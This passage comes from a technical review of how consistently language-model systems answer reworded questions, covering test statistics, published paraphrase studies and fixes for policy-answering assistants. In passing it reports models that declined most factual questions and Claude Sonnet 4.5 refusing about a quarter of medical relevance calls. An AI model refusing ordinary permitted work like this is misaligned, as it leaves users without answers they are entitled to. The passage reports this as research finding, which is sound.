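The 25 models come from only eight vendors, and seven of the models are from Alibaba. Models from one vendor share training text and methods, so the same weakness can appear in several of them. All four effects pass if the models are treated as independent evidence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the models by vendor, the margins of error grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the claims for preference and relevance no longer held. They had learnt the need for this from the first version of their paper, which tested three models from one vendor and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of model. They have since withdrawn that claim.

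Much of the effect on coherence comes from its five-point scale, on which a rewording can change the verdict in more ways. Reducing the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low" shrank the effect from −0.181 to −0.074. Similarly, a test of policy answers that records only yes or no will find fewer changes than one that also records conditions, amounts and deadlines, so a low rate of change on the simpler test is not evidence of a better system.

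### Why a noisy system can look stable

Subtracting the baseline can hide a real effect if the baseline is low. For example, suppose a model assigns 60% probability to "yes" and 40% to "no" under one wording, and the reverse under the other. If it always gives the more probable verdict, the repeats always agree and the two wordings never do, so $\Delta = -1$. If it instead samples its verdict from those probabilities, the repeats agree 52% of the time and the wordings 48%, so $\Delta = -0.04$, even though the wording changes the probabilities by the same amount.

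In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and the entire effect disappeared. They now draw no conclusion from a model's result on a task if its repeat agreement is below 0.90, which excluded 11 of 98 results. This rule affects the estimates because it filters on a number that is also part of the result. Without the rule, the average effect would shrink to −0.158 on coherence and grow to −0.039 on relevance, but the main conclusions would still hold.

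They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sent the same items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, but repeat agreement fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured effect, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, even though the model's verdicts had become much less reliable. A tester should measure an employer's system as employees will use it, and check repeat agreement before interpreting the difference.

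Missing answers can distort the result too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the relevance calls, which concerned medical papers. A rewording can cause a refusal, so dropping the refusals leaves a biased selection of pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead calculated two extremes, counting every pair with a refusal first as a disagreement and then as an agreement. This put the model's agreement across wordings between 0.486 and 0.746. In a policy test, a refusal is itself a recorded outcome, so the tester can avoid the problem by keeping those pairs.

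Repeating each prompt helps separate the effect of rewording from chance variation, but it can't show whether the rewording also changed the meaning. If two instructions ask for slightly different judgements, that difference lowers agreement across wordings without affecting the baseline agreement between repeats of the same wording. JudgeSense's instruction pairs have not yet been independently checked for equivalence, so part of the measured effect may be a reasonable response to a changed instruction.

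### How many questions a test needs

Small tests often miss rare changes. If each paraphrase independently has a 3% chance of changing the conclusion, ten paraphrases will show no change 74% of the time, and it takes 99 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A clean result therefore has to come with an upper bound. Suppose a tester uses 300 unrelated seeds with one paraphrase each and finds no changed conclusions. If the true rate is $u$, this happens with probability $(1-u)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

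$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

Three divided by the number of seeds is a handy approximation. If a company handles 5,000 such questions a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 50 changed conclusions.

Detecting an improvement takes more seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%, a developer needs roughly 1,100 unrelated seeds for each version of the system, if the two versions get different questions. JudgeSense used up to 250 items per task, which was often too few. In 36 of the 87 results that Bellibatlu and colleagues were willing to interpret, the measured effect was smaller than the smallest one the test could reliably detect, so a small effect in those results is not evidence that the model is stable.

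### Why ten paraphrases are not ten observations

Writing ten paraphrases for each of 30 seeds produces 300 comparisons with much less work than finding 300 seeds. But comparisons from the same seed are not independent, because the paraphrases share its facts and depend on the same rule. If the system misunderstands the five-day limit, it may get most wordings of the seven-day question wrong. The comparisons also share the system's answer to the seed. In the invented results, the system gave one odd answer to the seven-day seed, and a tester who compares each paraphrase with that answer would count four changes.

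Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and they measure how similar its members are with the intraclass correlation $\rho$. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if a change under one paraphrase says nothing about the others, and 1 if all the paraphrases of a seed change together or not at all. With $m$ paraphrases per seed, $n$ comparisons are worth only

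$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026) gives a real example. The study collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, 2,400 in all. With a correlation of 0.258, they were worth about 407.

With 30 seeds, ten paraphrases of each and a correlation of 0.5 within each seed, the 300 comparisons provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If no conclusion changes, the upper bound on the rate of change is about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent comparisons would give. With a correlation of 1, the comparisons are equivalent to only 30 independent ones, and the bound is nearly 10%. The correlation can't be estimated from a test in which nothing changed, so the tester has to take a value from an earlier test or assume the worst case of 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also warns that this correction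 is only an approximation for calculating such bounds.

When there are some changes, the tester can calculate the margin of error from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which start from the usual formula and add a term for every pair of results in the same cluster. For a count of changed conclusions, this comes to almost exactly

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}(k_c - m_c r)^2}$$

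Here $m_c$ is the number of paraphrases of seed $c$, $k_c$ is how many of them changed the conclusion, and $r$ is the overall rate. The formula compares each seed's changes with the number expected at that rate. Suppose 100 seeds have ten paraphrases each, and 40 of the 1,000 paraphrases changed the conclusion. The usual formula gives a rate of 4% with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. If all 40 changes come from just four seeds, the margin is actually about 3.8 points.

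Bellibatlu and colleagues used a bootstrap, which needs no formula. The tester draws whole paraphrase sets at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original test. The tester then recalculates the rate, repeats this 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting rates. Drawing single paraphrases instead would ignore how they are clustered in sets. The method fails when no conclusion changed in the original test, because every draw then gives a rate of zero.

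Clusters can exist at more than one level. JudgeSense took its 250 relevance items from only 50 topics, so Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their calculation with whole topics as the clusters. This time the intervals barely widened. In a policy test, several seeds may depend on the same handbook sentence, and the tester can check in the same way whether that matters.

For a fixed number of comparisons, using more seed questions usually improves an estimate of the typical rate more than using more paraphrases of each seed. If results from the same seed have a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 comparisons give as much information as about 270 independent ones when they come from 100 seeds with ten paraphrases each, and about 770 when they come from 500 seeds with two each. Long lists of paraphrases are more useful in a search for the worst case.

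Clustering is less of a problem when a tester compares two systems on the same paraphrase sets. A difficult question affects both systems, so taking the difference between their results within each set before averaging removes much of the variation between questions.

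## What paraphrase tests have found

Large paraphrase tests tend to use trivia, mathematics and exam questions, because a program can easily grade short answers. Tests on legal and insurance questions are smaller. Results vary widely between studies, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers reworded the questions and what they counted. In one study, the most consistent model gave its usual answer about 91% of the time, while in another, models reached a unanimous conclusion in fewer than one case in 200.

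### Factual questions and mathematics

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,781 questions, taking factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. Average accuracy across all wordings was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and always within 7.3 points. Individual answers were much less consistent. Depending on the model and benchmark, up to 23% of questions got a different grade under the original wording than under most wordings, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades.

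These are the results for GPT-4.1, which did best on the factual questions:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mismatch rate | Sets with conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

The lower accuracy on reworded GSM8K problems may have more to do with the paraphrases than with the models. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, whether they had solved 63% of the original problems or 95%. A similar loss for every model also revealed the faulty template in JudgeSense. Human annotators disputed 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases they read. If each of those had turned a right answer into a wrong one, GPT-4.1 would have lost about seven points, more than the 4.3 it did lose. Its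 accuracy by majority vote hardly changed (93.6%), which also fits a few bad paraphrases spread across many questions.

The same explanation can't account for most of the mismatches on TruthfulQA. The annotators disputed only 2% of its paraphrases, and average accuracy rose for five models and fell for eight, but mismatch rates still ranged from 9% to 23%.

Some of the inconsistency could be chance, since Faghih and colleagues used deterministic settings instead of repeating each question, and some could be grading error. Four judge models graded the factual answers, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed, including GPT-4.1-mini and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the judges misgrade the answer to one wording, the grades for that set of paraphrases conflict even when the tested model's answers agree.

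Some models were consistent because they declined to answer. On SimpleQA, Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B had the lowest mismatch rates, at 1.8% and 2.6%. In a related experiment that used some of the same questions, they declined to answer 97% and 95% of the questions, respectively.

Faghih and colleagues compared six versions of Qwen 3 with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). From the smallest version to the one with 14 billion, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% to 3.3% on GSM8K and from 21.9% to 11.7% on TruthfulQA. The largest version was slightly less consistent than the 14-billion one on three of the four benchmarks, so the benefit of size seems to level off. On SimpleQA, the smallest version had the lowest mismatch rate of the six, but it got none of the questions right, so its grades could only vary between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

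The Qwen 3 models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. With this switched on, accuracy and consistency improved on average, but considerable instability remained.

### Multiple-choice exams

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran a far larger test with simpler answers. They took about 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, and put all six wordings to 34 models. They treated the option number with the highest probability as the model's answer. On average, a model chose the same option under all six wordings for 70–85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. For a few questions, it chose each of the four options at least once.

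No person checked these paraphrases, though Lunardi and colleagues say they plan manual checks. As evidence that the paraphrases are sound, they cite the steady rise in the number of different answers as they add more wordings. But adding a wording can never reduce that number, so faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern. They also prompted GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", and many multiple-choice items are fragments that the options are supposed to complete. A paraphrase that finishes the sentence may add a fact or even give an answer. They didn't repeat identical questions either, but taking the most probable option leaves little room for random variation.

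Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better. Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each test by picking one wording of every question at random, and classed a model as worse if its original score was above the middle half of its 1,000 scores on these versions. These scores barely vary on a test with thousands of questions, so a drop of well under a point could count as worse.

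Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79). Lunardi and colleagues can't fully explain the result for small models, but it may be partly because some of them pick the same option number every time, whatever the question. In their table of scores, Falcon 7B, EuroLLM 1.7B and two sizes of Bloom have the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. Always picking the same option number would produce these matching scores, and would make the models perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time.

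GPT-4o mini could change the vocabulary and the grammar together. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, separated the two. In one version of each question, a Llama model replaced words with synonyms. In the other it kept the words and changed the structure, for example from active to passive. The table shows how much the average score of 23 models fell:

| Benchmark | Task | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
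|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four options | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD | Find the answer in a passage (word overlap) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA | Answer clinical questions freely (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on vocabulary than on grammar. However, in their published MMLU example, the synonym version also changed the answer options. The question is about Abraham Maslow's theory of motives, and the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", even though the prompt told the Llama model to preserve technical terms. The structural version didn't change the options. On SQuAD, where a special instruction protected the answer phrase, synonyms did only slightly more harm than structural changes. So part of the large effect on MMLU probably comes from altered technical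 terms, the same error as turning "annual leave" into "days off". Kostić and colleagues don't report a human check of how common this was. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, but didn't measure a repeat baseline.

They also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, and concluded that bigger models are not always more robust. But a model that scores close to the 25% expected from guessing has few points to lose. Llama-3.2-3B scored 58.0% and lost 7.0 points when synonyms were substituted, which is 21% of its lead over guessing. Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.4% and lost 9.3 points, or 17% of its lead. By this measure, the larger Llama was more robust, which matches the results on SQuAD and AMEGA, where larger models tended to lose less.

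The two studies also seem to disagree about rankings. Lunardi and colleagues found that model rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every benchmark. Kostić and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 or more on MMLU but only 0.87 to 0.93 on SQuAD and AMEGA, and warn that leaderboards are brittle. A likely reason is that the models' scores are closer together on some benchmarks than on others. MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, so small changes seldom altered the order, whereas 18 of the 23 models scored between 30 and 40 on AMEGA.

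### Yes-or-no questions

People often ask policy questions in yes-or-no form, which makes it easy for a model to favour one answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested four changes to yes-or-no questions: using a synonym, an antonym, an expression that seeks agreement, and a stronger expression of that kind. Many models answered "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and many were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. Under the leave policy, an antonym might turn "Is my manager's approval compulsory?" into "Is my manager's approval optional?", changing the correct answer from yes to no. A model that favours "yes" would give that answer to both questions and get the second one wrong.

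Asking a model to agree can also make it less likely to do so. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on sentences that ended in "right?" or "maybe?". In one version of the test, 103 of the models agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 27 percentage points on average. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model newer than any that Faghih, Lunardi or Kostić tested, agreed 32 points less often with "right?" than with a neutral question, and 14 points more often with "maybe?". It was one of 35 models that agreed significantly less often when the user sounded sure. Both old and new models showed a gap between the two endings.

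This looks like the reverse of the result in *Ask Don't Tell*, where sycophancy rose with the user's confidence, but that study graded flattery and other traits of the reply, while this one counted agreement. The two endings are also not strict paraphrases, because it is easier to agree that someone should maybe do something than that they should do it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* acknowledges that this explains part of the gap. The gap was still 21 points in a version that used sentences such as "I should go with Luna, maybe?" and the neutral question "Should I go with Luna?"

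*BiAxisBias* (2026) measured how often answers changed when the same prompt was repeated, which the exam and trivia studies did not. It asked eight models whether they agreed with each of 40 statements, using five wordings of the question. To keep the wordings equivalent, the study excluded words such as "true" and "acceptable", which would have asked about facts or norms instead of agreement. Answers differed 7.0% of the time between two wordings and 4.2% of the time between two identical calls. Chance could therefore account for more than half of the disagreements that a test without repeats would attribute to wording.

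Five wordings have more chances to produce a disagreement than three repeats, so *BiAxisBias* also compared every possible set of three wordings with the three repeats. Rewording raised the share of sets with a disagreement by 4.25 percentage points. The plausible range is 0.97 to 7.47 points if each combination of model and statement counts as independent evidence, but −0.53 to 8.97 points if the results are grouped by model. The second range includes zero, so eight models are too few to establish that rewording would matter for other models.

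Small models often answer the same question inconsistently even when the wording stays the same. Pinhanez (2026) repeated questions at several temperatures and found that models with 2 to 10 billion parameters typically answered only 50–85% of them consistently, while results for models with 50 to 80 billion suggested much higher consistency. If a paraphrase test samples answers, a small model may therefore look sensitive to wording when most of the variation is random.

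Alhetelah and Ahmad asked 200 opinion questions that allowed only Yes, No or Neither, and measured consistency as the share of answers in a set of paraphrases that match the most common answer. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored about 91%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored somewhat lower. These scores can't be compared directly with the 47% of sets that contained conflicts in the study by Faghih and colleagues, because a set of five paraphrases with one odd answer still scores 80%. An average of 91% could mean that anywhere from 15% to 45% of the sets contain a conflict.

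High consistency can also come from giving nearly the same answer to everything. Cohen's kappa, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for this by discounting chance agreement. Suppose two models each give consistent answers 88% of the time. The one that answers "yes" to 90% of the questions has a kappa of about 0.33, while the one that answers "yes" to half of them has a kappa of 0.76. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored only 0.31, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the other three models. Their answers also matched each other's on 93% of the prompts, so both probably gave one answer most of the time.

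Alhetelah and Ahmad set the temperature to zero and didn't repeat identical prompts. One of them read all the paraphrases and corrected about 7%, but some doubtful ones remain. Their published example starts with "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" One paraphrase asks whether students should "have the right" to attend without paying fees. Another asks whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden", and that burden could include rent and food. Someone with settled views could give different answers to these questions, so part of the measured inconsistency may be reasonable.

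They suggest that training and design matter more for robustness than model size alone. They can't test this with their data because the developers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash have not disclosed the models' sizes.

### Insurance disputes and the ordinary meaning of words

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, an American court had to interpret a contractor's insurance cover for "landscaping" after an accident on a trampoline he had set into a family's back garden. One judge, Kevin Newsom, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of the word. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers to such questions depend on how the user asks them.

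They used 138 disputes based on real insurance contracts. In one, a car policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and the driver claims for a navigation system damaged in an accident. The contract and the facts stayed the same each time, and only the final question changed. It took nine forms:

- is he covered, "yes or no", or the same with "no or yes"
- is he not covered
- do you agree that he is covered, or that he is not
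- do you disagree that he is covered, or that he is not
- choose A (covered) or B (not covered), or the same options in reverse order

Fifteen models answered all nine forms. Purushothama and colleagues translated each answer into "covered" or "not covered", so that a correct switch from "yes" to "no" would not count as a change. The conclusion was the same under every form in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

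Some models' answers barely depended on the dispute. Under the plain "yes or no" form, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered that every claimant was covered. Across the nine forms, its conclusions split five to four in 129 disputes. A model that always answered "yes" or A would produce the same split, because those answers mean "covered" in five of the forms and "not covered" in four.

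GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was more consistent than the headline figure indicates. It reached the same conclusion on all nine forms of the question for five disputes, and on eight of the nine for another 63. Together, these make up about half the disputes.

The forms are also harder than ordinary paraphrases. Purushothama and colleagues note that people struggle with "do you disagree that he is not covered". Somebody who can't decide might answer "no" to both the "agree" and the "disagree" question without contradicting themselves. When the researchers left out the four forms that most often produced the odd answer, unanimity rose to 33%. The human data came from a survey with a single form of the question, so it doesn't show how consistent people would be across all nine.

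No separate group checked that the forms were equivalent, but they are short enough for readers to check themselves. Purushothama and colleagues took each judgement from the probabilities of the first token, so random variation should have little effect on the open models' results. Hua and colleagues found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of scoring can exaggerate sensitivity to wording. In the Purushothama study, however, a manual comparison suggested that the probabilities were more reliable than the written answers.

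The survey also gave a rough measure of accuracy. With the plain "yes or no" form and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority of respondents in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for answering "covered" every time. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could go "prompt shopping", trying one wording after another until a model gives the answer they want.

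An earlier test by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi (not the Choi who made RoParQ) used far more paraphrases and far fewer cases. According to a summary by Purushothama and colleagues, Choi tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found considerable sensitivity to wording across different models, training methods and ways of reading the output. Five scenarios is a small sample, and if results within a scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 paraphrases provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

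Free paraphrasing is also risky when a dispute is about the meaning of one word. Replacing "landscaping" with "gardening" changes the word in dispute, and a reviewer would need weeks to check 10,000 paraphrases for such changes. Purushothama and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the contract and the facts unchanged.

### What explains the differences

The table sets out the studies whose results are easiest to compare.

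| Study | Questions | Check on the paraphrases | Identical question repeated? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Facts and mathematics | Automatic, with people checking about 1,250 pairs | No, deterministic settings | Conflicting grades in up to 47% of sets |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Multiple-choice exams | No manual check | No, most probable option | More than one answer to 15–30% of questions |
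| Kostić and colleagues | Exams, reading, clinical cases | No human check reported | No, temperature zero | MMLU accuracy down 7.7 points with synonyms, 1.6 with new structure |
| *BiAxisBias* | Agreement with statements | Five fixed wordings with certain words banned | Yes | 7.0% disagreement between wordings, 4.2% between repeats |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Opinions | One author read them all | No, temperature zero | About 91% consistency for the best model |
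| Purushothama and colleagues | Insurance disputes | Nine fixed forms | No, first-token probabilities | Unanimous in 9 of 2,070 cases |

The type of rewording makes the biggest difference. Three of the figures measure nearly the same thing, how often a model gives one answer under every wording: 0.4% for the nine insurance forms, 33% for the five milder ones, and 70–85% for the six wordings of the exam questions, where the paraphrasing model was instructed to avoid negations. The tasks and models also differ, but within the insurance test, removing four awkward forms changed the result far more than switching models did.

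Reversed questions also affect which models score well. A model that always chose the same option would get a perfect consistency score in the exam test, but a model that always said "yes" got one of the worst scores in the insurance test. Like contrast questions, a few carefully worded reversals will therefore catch some of the models that ignore the question.

Mismatch rates vary with the task, even when the model and method stay the same. GPT-4.1's rate was 13.9% on the obscure facts in SimpleQA, many of which it didn't know, and 3.1% on school mathematics. A policy question differs from both because the answer should be in the text that the system receives. SQuAD and the insurance disputes are the closest to this, but Kostić and colleagues reworded the SQuAD passages along with the questions, which is like rewriting the handbook. The insurance test made each model choose between "covered"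 and "not covered", so it couldn't detect whether rewording a question made the model omit a condition. None of the studies in the table tested a system that first has to search a handbook for the right rule.

Once scoring is taken into account, the studies agree fairly well that more capable models are usually more consistent across paraphrases. The exceptions are weak models that look consistent because they refuse or repeat themselves. It is uncertain how far this extends to the newest models, since most of the evidence comes from models that their developers have replaced.

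The studies still differ on whether reasoning improves consistency. Faghih and colleagues found that it made the Qwen 3 models more consistent. In a side experiment, Lunardi and colleagues had each model write five chains of reasoning and took a majority vote, and consistency fell by about 7%. Many of their models couldn't reason reliably on request and invented steps, and generating several different chains reintroduces randomness. The Qwen 3 models have a built-in reasoning mode, and Faghih and colleagues used deterministic settings, so their result is the better guide to current systems.

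## Why a system's conclusion changes with the wording, and what reduces it

When a reworded question gets a different conclusion, the wording may have changed which passages the search found, how the model interpreted the asker's situation, or how it reasoned from the passages and facts to an answer. Each cause needs a different fix, and the cause is seldom clear from the answers alone.

### Finding where the change starts

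Suppose an employer's system stores the two sentences of the leave policy as separate passages and gives the model only the best match. The seed question contains "carry them over", so the search returns the sentence about carry-over. The paraphrase from the first section has "Can I move those days into next year?" instead, and its opening words, "Four days of my annual leave are still unused", resemble the sentence "Unused annual leave lapses on 31 December". The search therefore returns that sentence. The model reasonably answers "No. Your leave lapses on 31 December", because it didn't receive the sentence about carry-over.

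To locate the cause, the tester repeats the test and lets less vary each time. The counts below are invented results for 200 valid paraphrases:

| Run | What every wording shares | Changed conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The system and the policy | 24 |
| Fixed passages | The same retrieved passages as well | 11 |
| Fixed facts | The same passages and one list of stated facts | 6 |
| Identical input | The same passages, facts and final question | 4 |

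In the leave example, the conclusions match once the model receives both policy sentences with each wording, so retrieval caused the difference. If the paraphrase still got a "no", the model might have misread the facts, perhaps by taking the four days to be left over from two years ago. A list that says "employee; two years of service; four unused days of annual leave" would prevent that. If the list didn't help, the tester would look at the final question. "Does the policy stop me from carrying them over?" could lead a model to search for a prohibition and stop at the sentence about lapsing.

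The run with identical input is the repeat baseline. By these counts, retrieval accounts for 13 of the 24 changes, misread facts for five, the final question for two and chance for four. A gap as small as that between six and four may be due to chance, so every run needs repeats. The differences are also net figures, because fixing the passages can repair some pairs of answers and break others. Following individual pairs from run to run shows both effects.

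It is safer for a person to choose the fixed passages, picking those that the correct conclusion depends on. Reusing the passages retrieved for the seed is easier, but here that would supply only the carry-over sentence, which requires approval "before that date" without saying which date. Every wording would then get an answer without a deadline, and the test would show no disagreement. The list of facts should contain only what the question states, because an entry such as "manager's approval: unknown" would signal to the model that approval matters.

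### How much of the inconsistency comes from retrieval

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a study from Capital One and the University of Maryland, compared normal runs with fixed passages on six sets of general questions. The system searched Wikipedia and gave five passages to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In the fixed run, every paraphrase got the passages that the original question had retrieved. A judge model then decided whether pairs of answers agreed:

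| Question set | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, fixed passages | Overlap between passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 88.5% | 32.5% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 71.9% | 46.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% | 76.4% | 52.4% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% | 74.2% | 27.1% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% | 68.2% | 38.9% |

Fixing the passages removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The rest came from the model, even though it had the same evidence each time. On Natural Questions, fixing the passages raised agreement from 41.5% to 67.0% where the overlap between passages retrieved for different wordings was below 0.2, but only from 64.9% to 69.2% where it was above 0.5.

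Some of the remaining disagreement may come from paraphrases that change the question's meaning. In early trials, "What nationality was Person X?" became a question about the person's ethnic background. For the four sets with short answers, the researchers showed the paraphrasing model the correct answer and told it to keep that answer valid. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions and 36.4% on these paraphrases, but only 27.4% on paraphrases written without the answer. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, which need longer answers, the paraphrasing model saw no answer, and the study describes no separate check of the paraphrases. The judge also had to count long answers as inconsistent if they gave different information, a much stricter rule than comparing material conclusions.

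The overlap in the table is the number of passages that two searches share, divided by the number of different passages they return between them. It is a weak guide to whether a policy answer will change. Two searches that share four of their five passages overlap by 4/6, or 0.67, but the passage they don't share could be the carry-over rule. Two others might share only that rule and overlap by 1/9, or 0.11. A more useful measure for a policy is how often each wording retrieves every sentence the conclusion depends on, which can be counted from the system's logs.

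### Repairing the search

The simplest repair for the leave policy is to store its two sentences as one passage. An employer with a short handbook could give the model the whole text every time, which removes this source of variation entirely but makes each answer slower and more expensive. The extra text can also interfere with the model's answers. In the Capital One study, when a system already trained for consistency received 15 passages instead of five, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 59% to 61%, but agreement fell from 59.3% to 56.1%.

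Another approach is to search with several wordings. Keymanesh, Elsner and Parthasarathy (2021), in *Privacy Policy Question Answering Assistant A Query-Guided Extractive Summarization Approach*, tried this for people who ask about privacy policies in everyday language. Their assistant reworded each question in three ways:

- More than 50 handwritten rules replaced everyday words with the policies' own terms, such as "phone" with "device" and "my" with "user's".
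- A program trained on 150 privacy policies replaced nouns and verbs with words that appear in similar contexts.
- Google Translate turned the question into German and back.

The assistant scored every passage of the policy against every rewording, kept each passage's best score and showed the user the highest-scoring passages. For 89.0% of 400 test questions, the top ten passages included at least one relevant passage, compared with 87.9% without the rewordings, a gain of about four questions. For the top five, the gain was about two questions. The ranking model had already been trained on real users' questions, so the rewordings may have added little help with everyday vocabulary.

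Keeping the best score across rewordings makes the system less likely to miss the right passage because of one unlucky wording. But a faulty rewording can also bring in the wrong passage, and words that appear in similar contexts often differ in meaning, such as "annual leave" and "sick leave". Keymanesh and colleagues measured whether the assistant found relevant text but did not check whether two users who asked the same thing saw the same text.

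Finding better passages doesn't guarantee better answers either. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a system to answer questions about 947 laws, standards and other documents on AI policy, and trained its search component on questions about them. On 50 test questions, the best version scored 0.75 for how high it ranked the first relevant passage, up from 0.64 (1 would mean always first). The share of all relevant passages that reached the top five rose from 22% to 29%, but the share in the top 20 fell from 59% to 48%.

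On a separate set of 300 questions, answer accuracy was 60.5% with the original search and 58.0% with the trained one. With a version of the answering model trained on people's preferences, the figures were 60.1% and 55.9%. Differences this small on 300 questions could be chance, so the results show no benefit and no clear harm.

Mathur and colleagues examined individual failures to find their causes. Some questions concerned recent policies that were missing from the collection, so the search returned related older documents and the model answered confidently from them. In other cases, the search returned a similarly worded rule from the wrong country. A complete staff handbook avoids the first problem, but a company with offices in several countries can easily have the second. Mathur and colleagues ran no paraphrase test, so the study doesn't show whether better retrieval made the answers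 more consistent.

### Settling the facts before answering

If the conclusion stops changing with the wording only when the tester supplies the facts as a list, the system can make such a list itself. Before the system searches or answers, a model restates each question in a fixed form, with fields for the asker's status, length of service, type and amount of leave, and what they want to know. The rest of the system receives only the form, so if two wordings produce the same form, only chance can make the conclusions differ.

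In the invented results of the diagnostic runs, the number of changed conclusions would fall from 24 to about four if every wording led to the same completed form. A real system would do worse, because filling in the form can introduce the same kinds of errors as translating a question into logic. At a minimum, the form needs a space for facts that fit no field, in the asker's own words. Using the form also requires an extra model call for each question and work to keep the fields in line with the policy.

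A fixed form also shows which facts are missing, so the system can ask for them. It should ask only when the reply could change the conclusion. Write $c(F, a)$ for the correct conclusion given the stated facts $F$ and a reply $a$. A follow-up question is worth asking if

$$c(F, a_1) \neq c(F, a_2) \quad \text{for some possible replies } a_1 \text{ and } a_2$$

Whether the line manager has approved in writing passes this test, but the employee's department does not. If a user writes "I have worked here for two years", the system should also ask whether they are an employee rather than assume it.

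Asking takes up the employee's time, and some won't know the answer or will leave before they reply. The system should give the conditional answer along with the question: "Yes, if your line manager approves in writing before 31 December. Have they done so?" Asking also can't make up for failed retrieval. A system that has found only the sentence about lapsing has no text that would lead it to mention a manager. A system may also ask under one wording and guess under another, so whether it asks needs a separate paraphrase test.

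### Adding other wordings to the prompt

Faghih and colleagues tried a remedy that needs neither a form nor training. They prompt the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user wants, and then give one answer. The idea is that the model may have learned the answer but fail to recall it under one particular wording. They tested this on some of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with the ordinary prompt to the result with self-paraphrasing. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out questions the model declined to answer.

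| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
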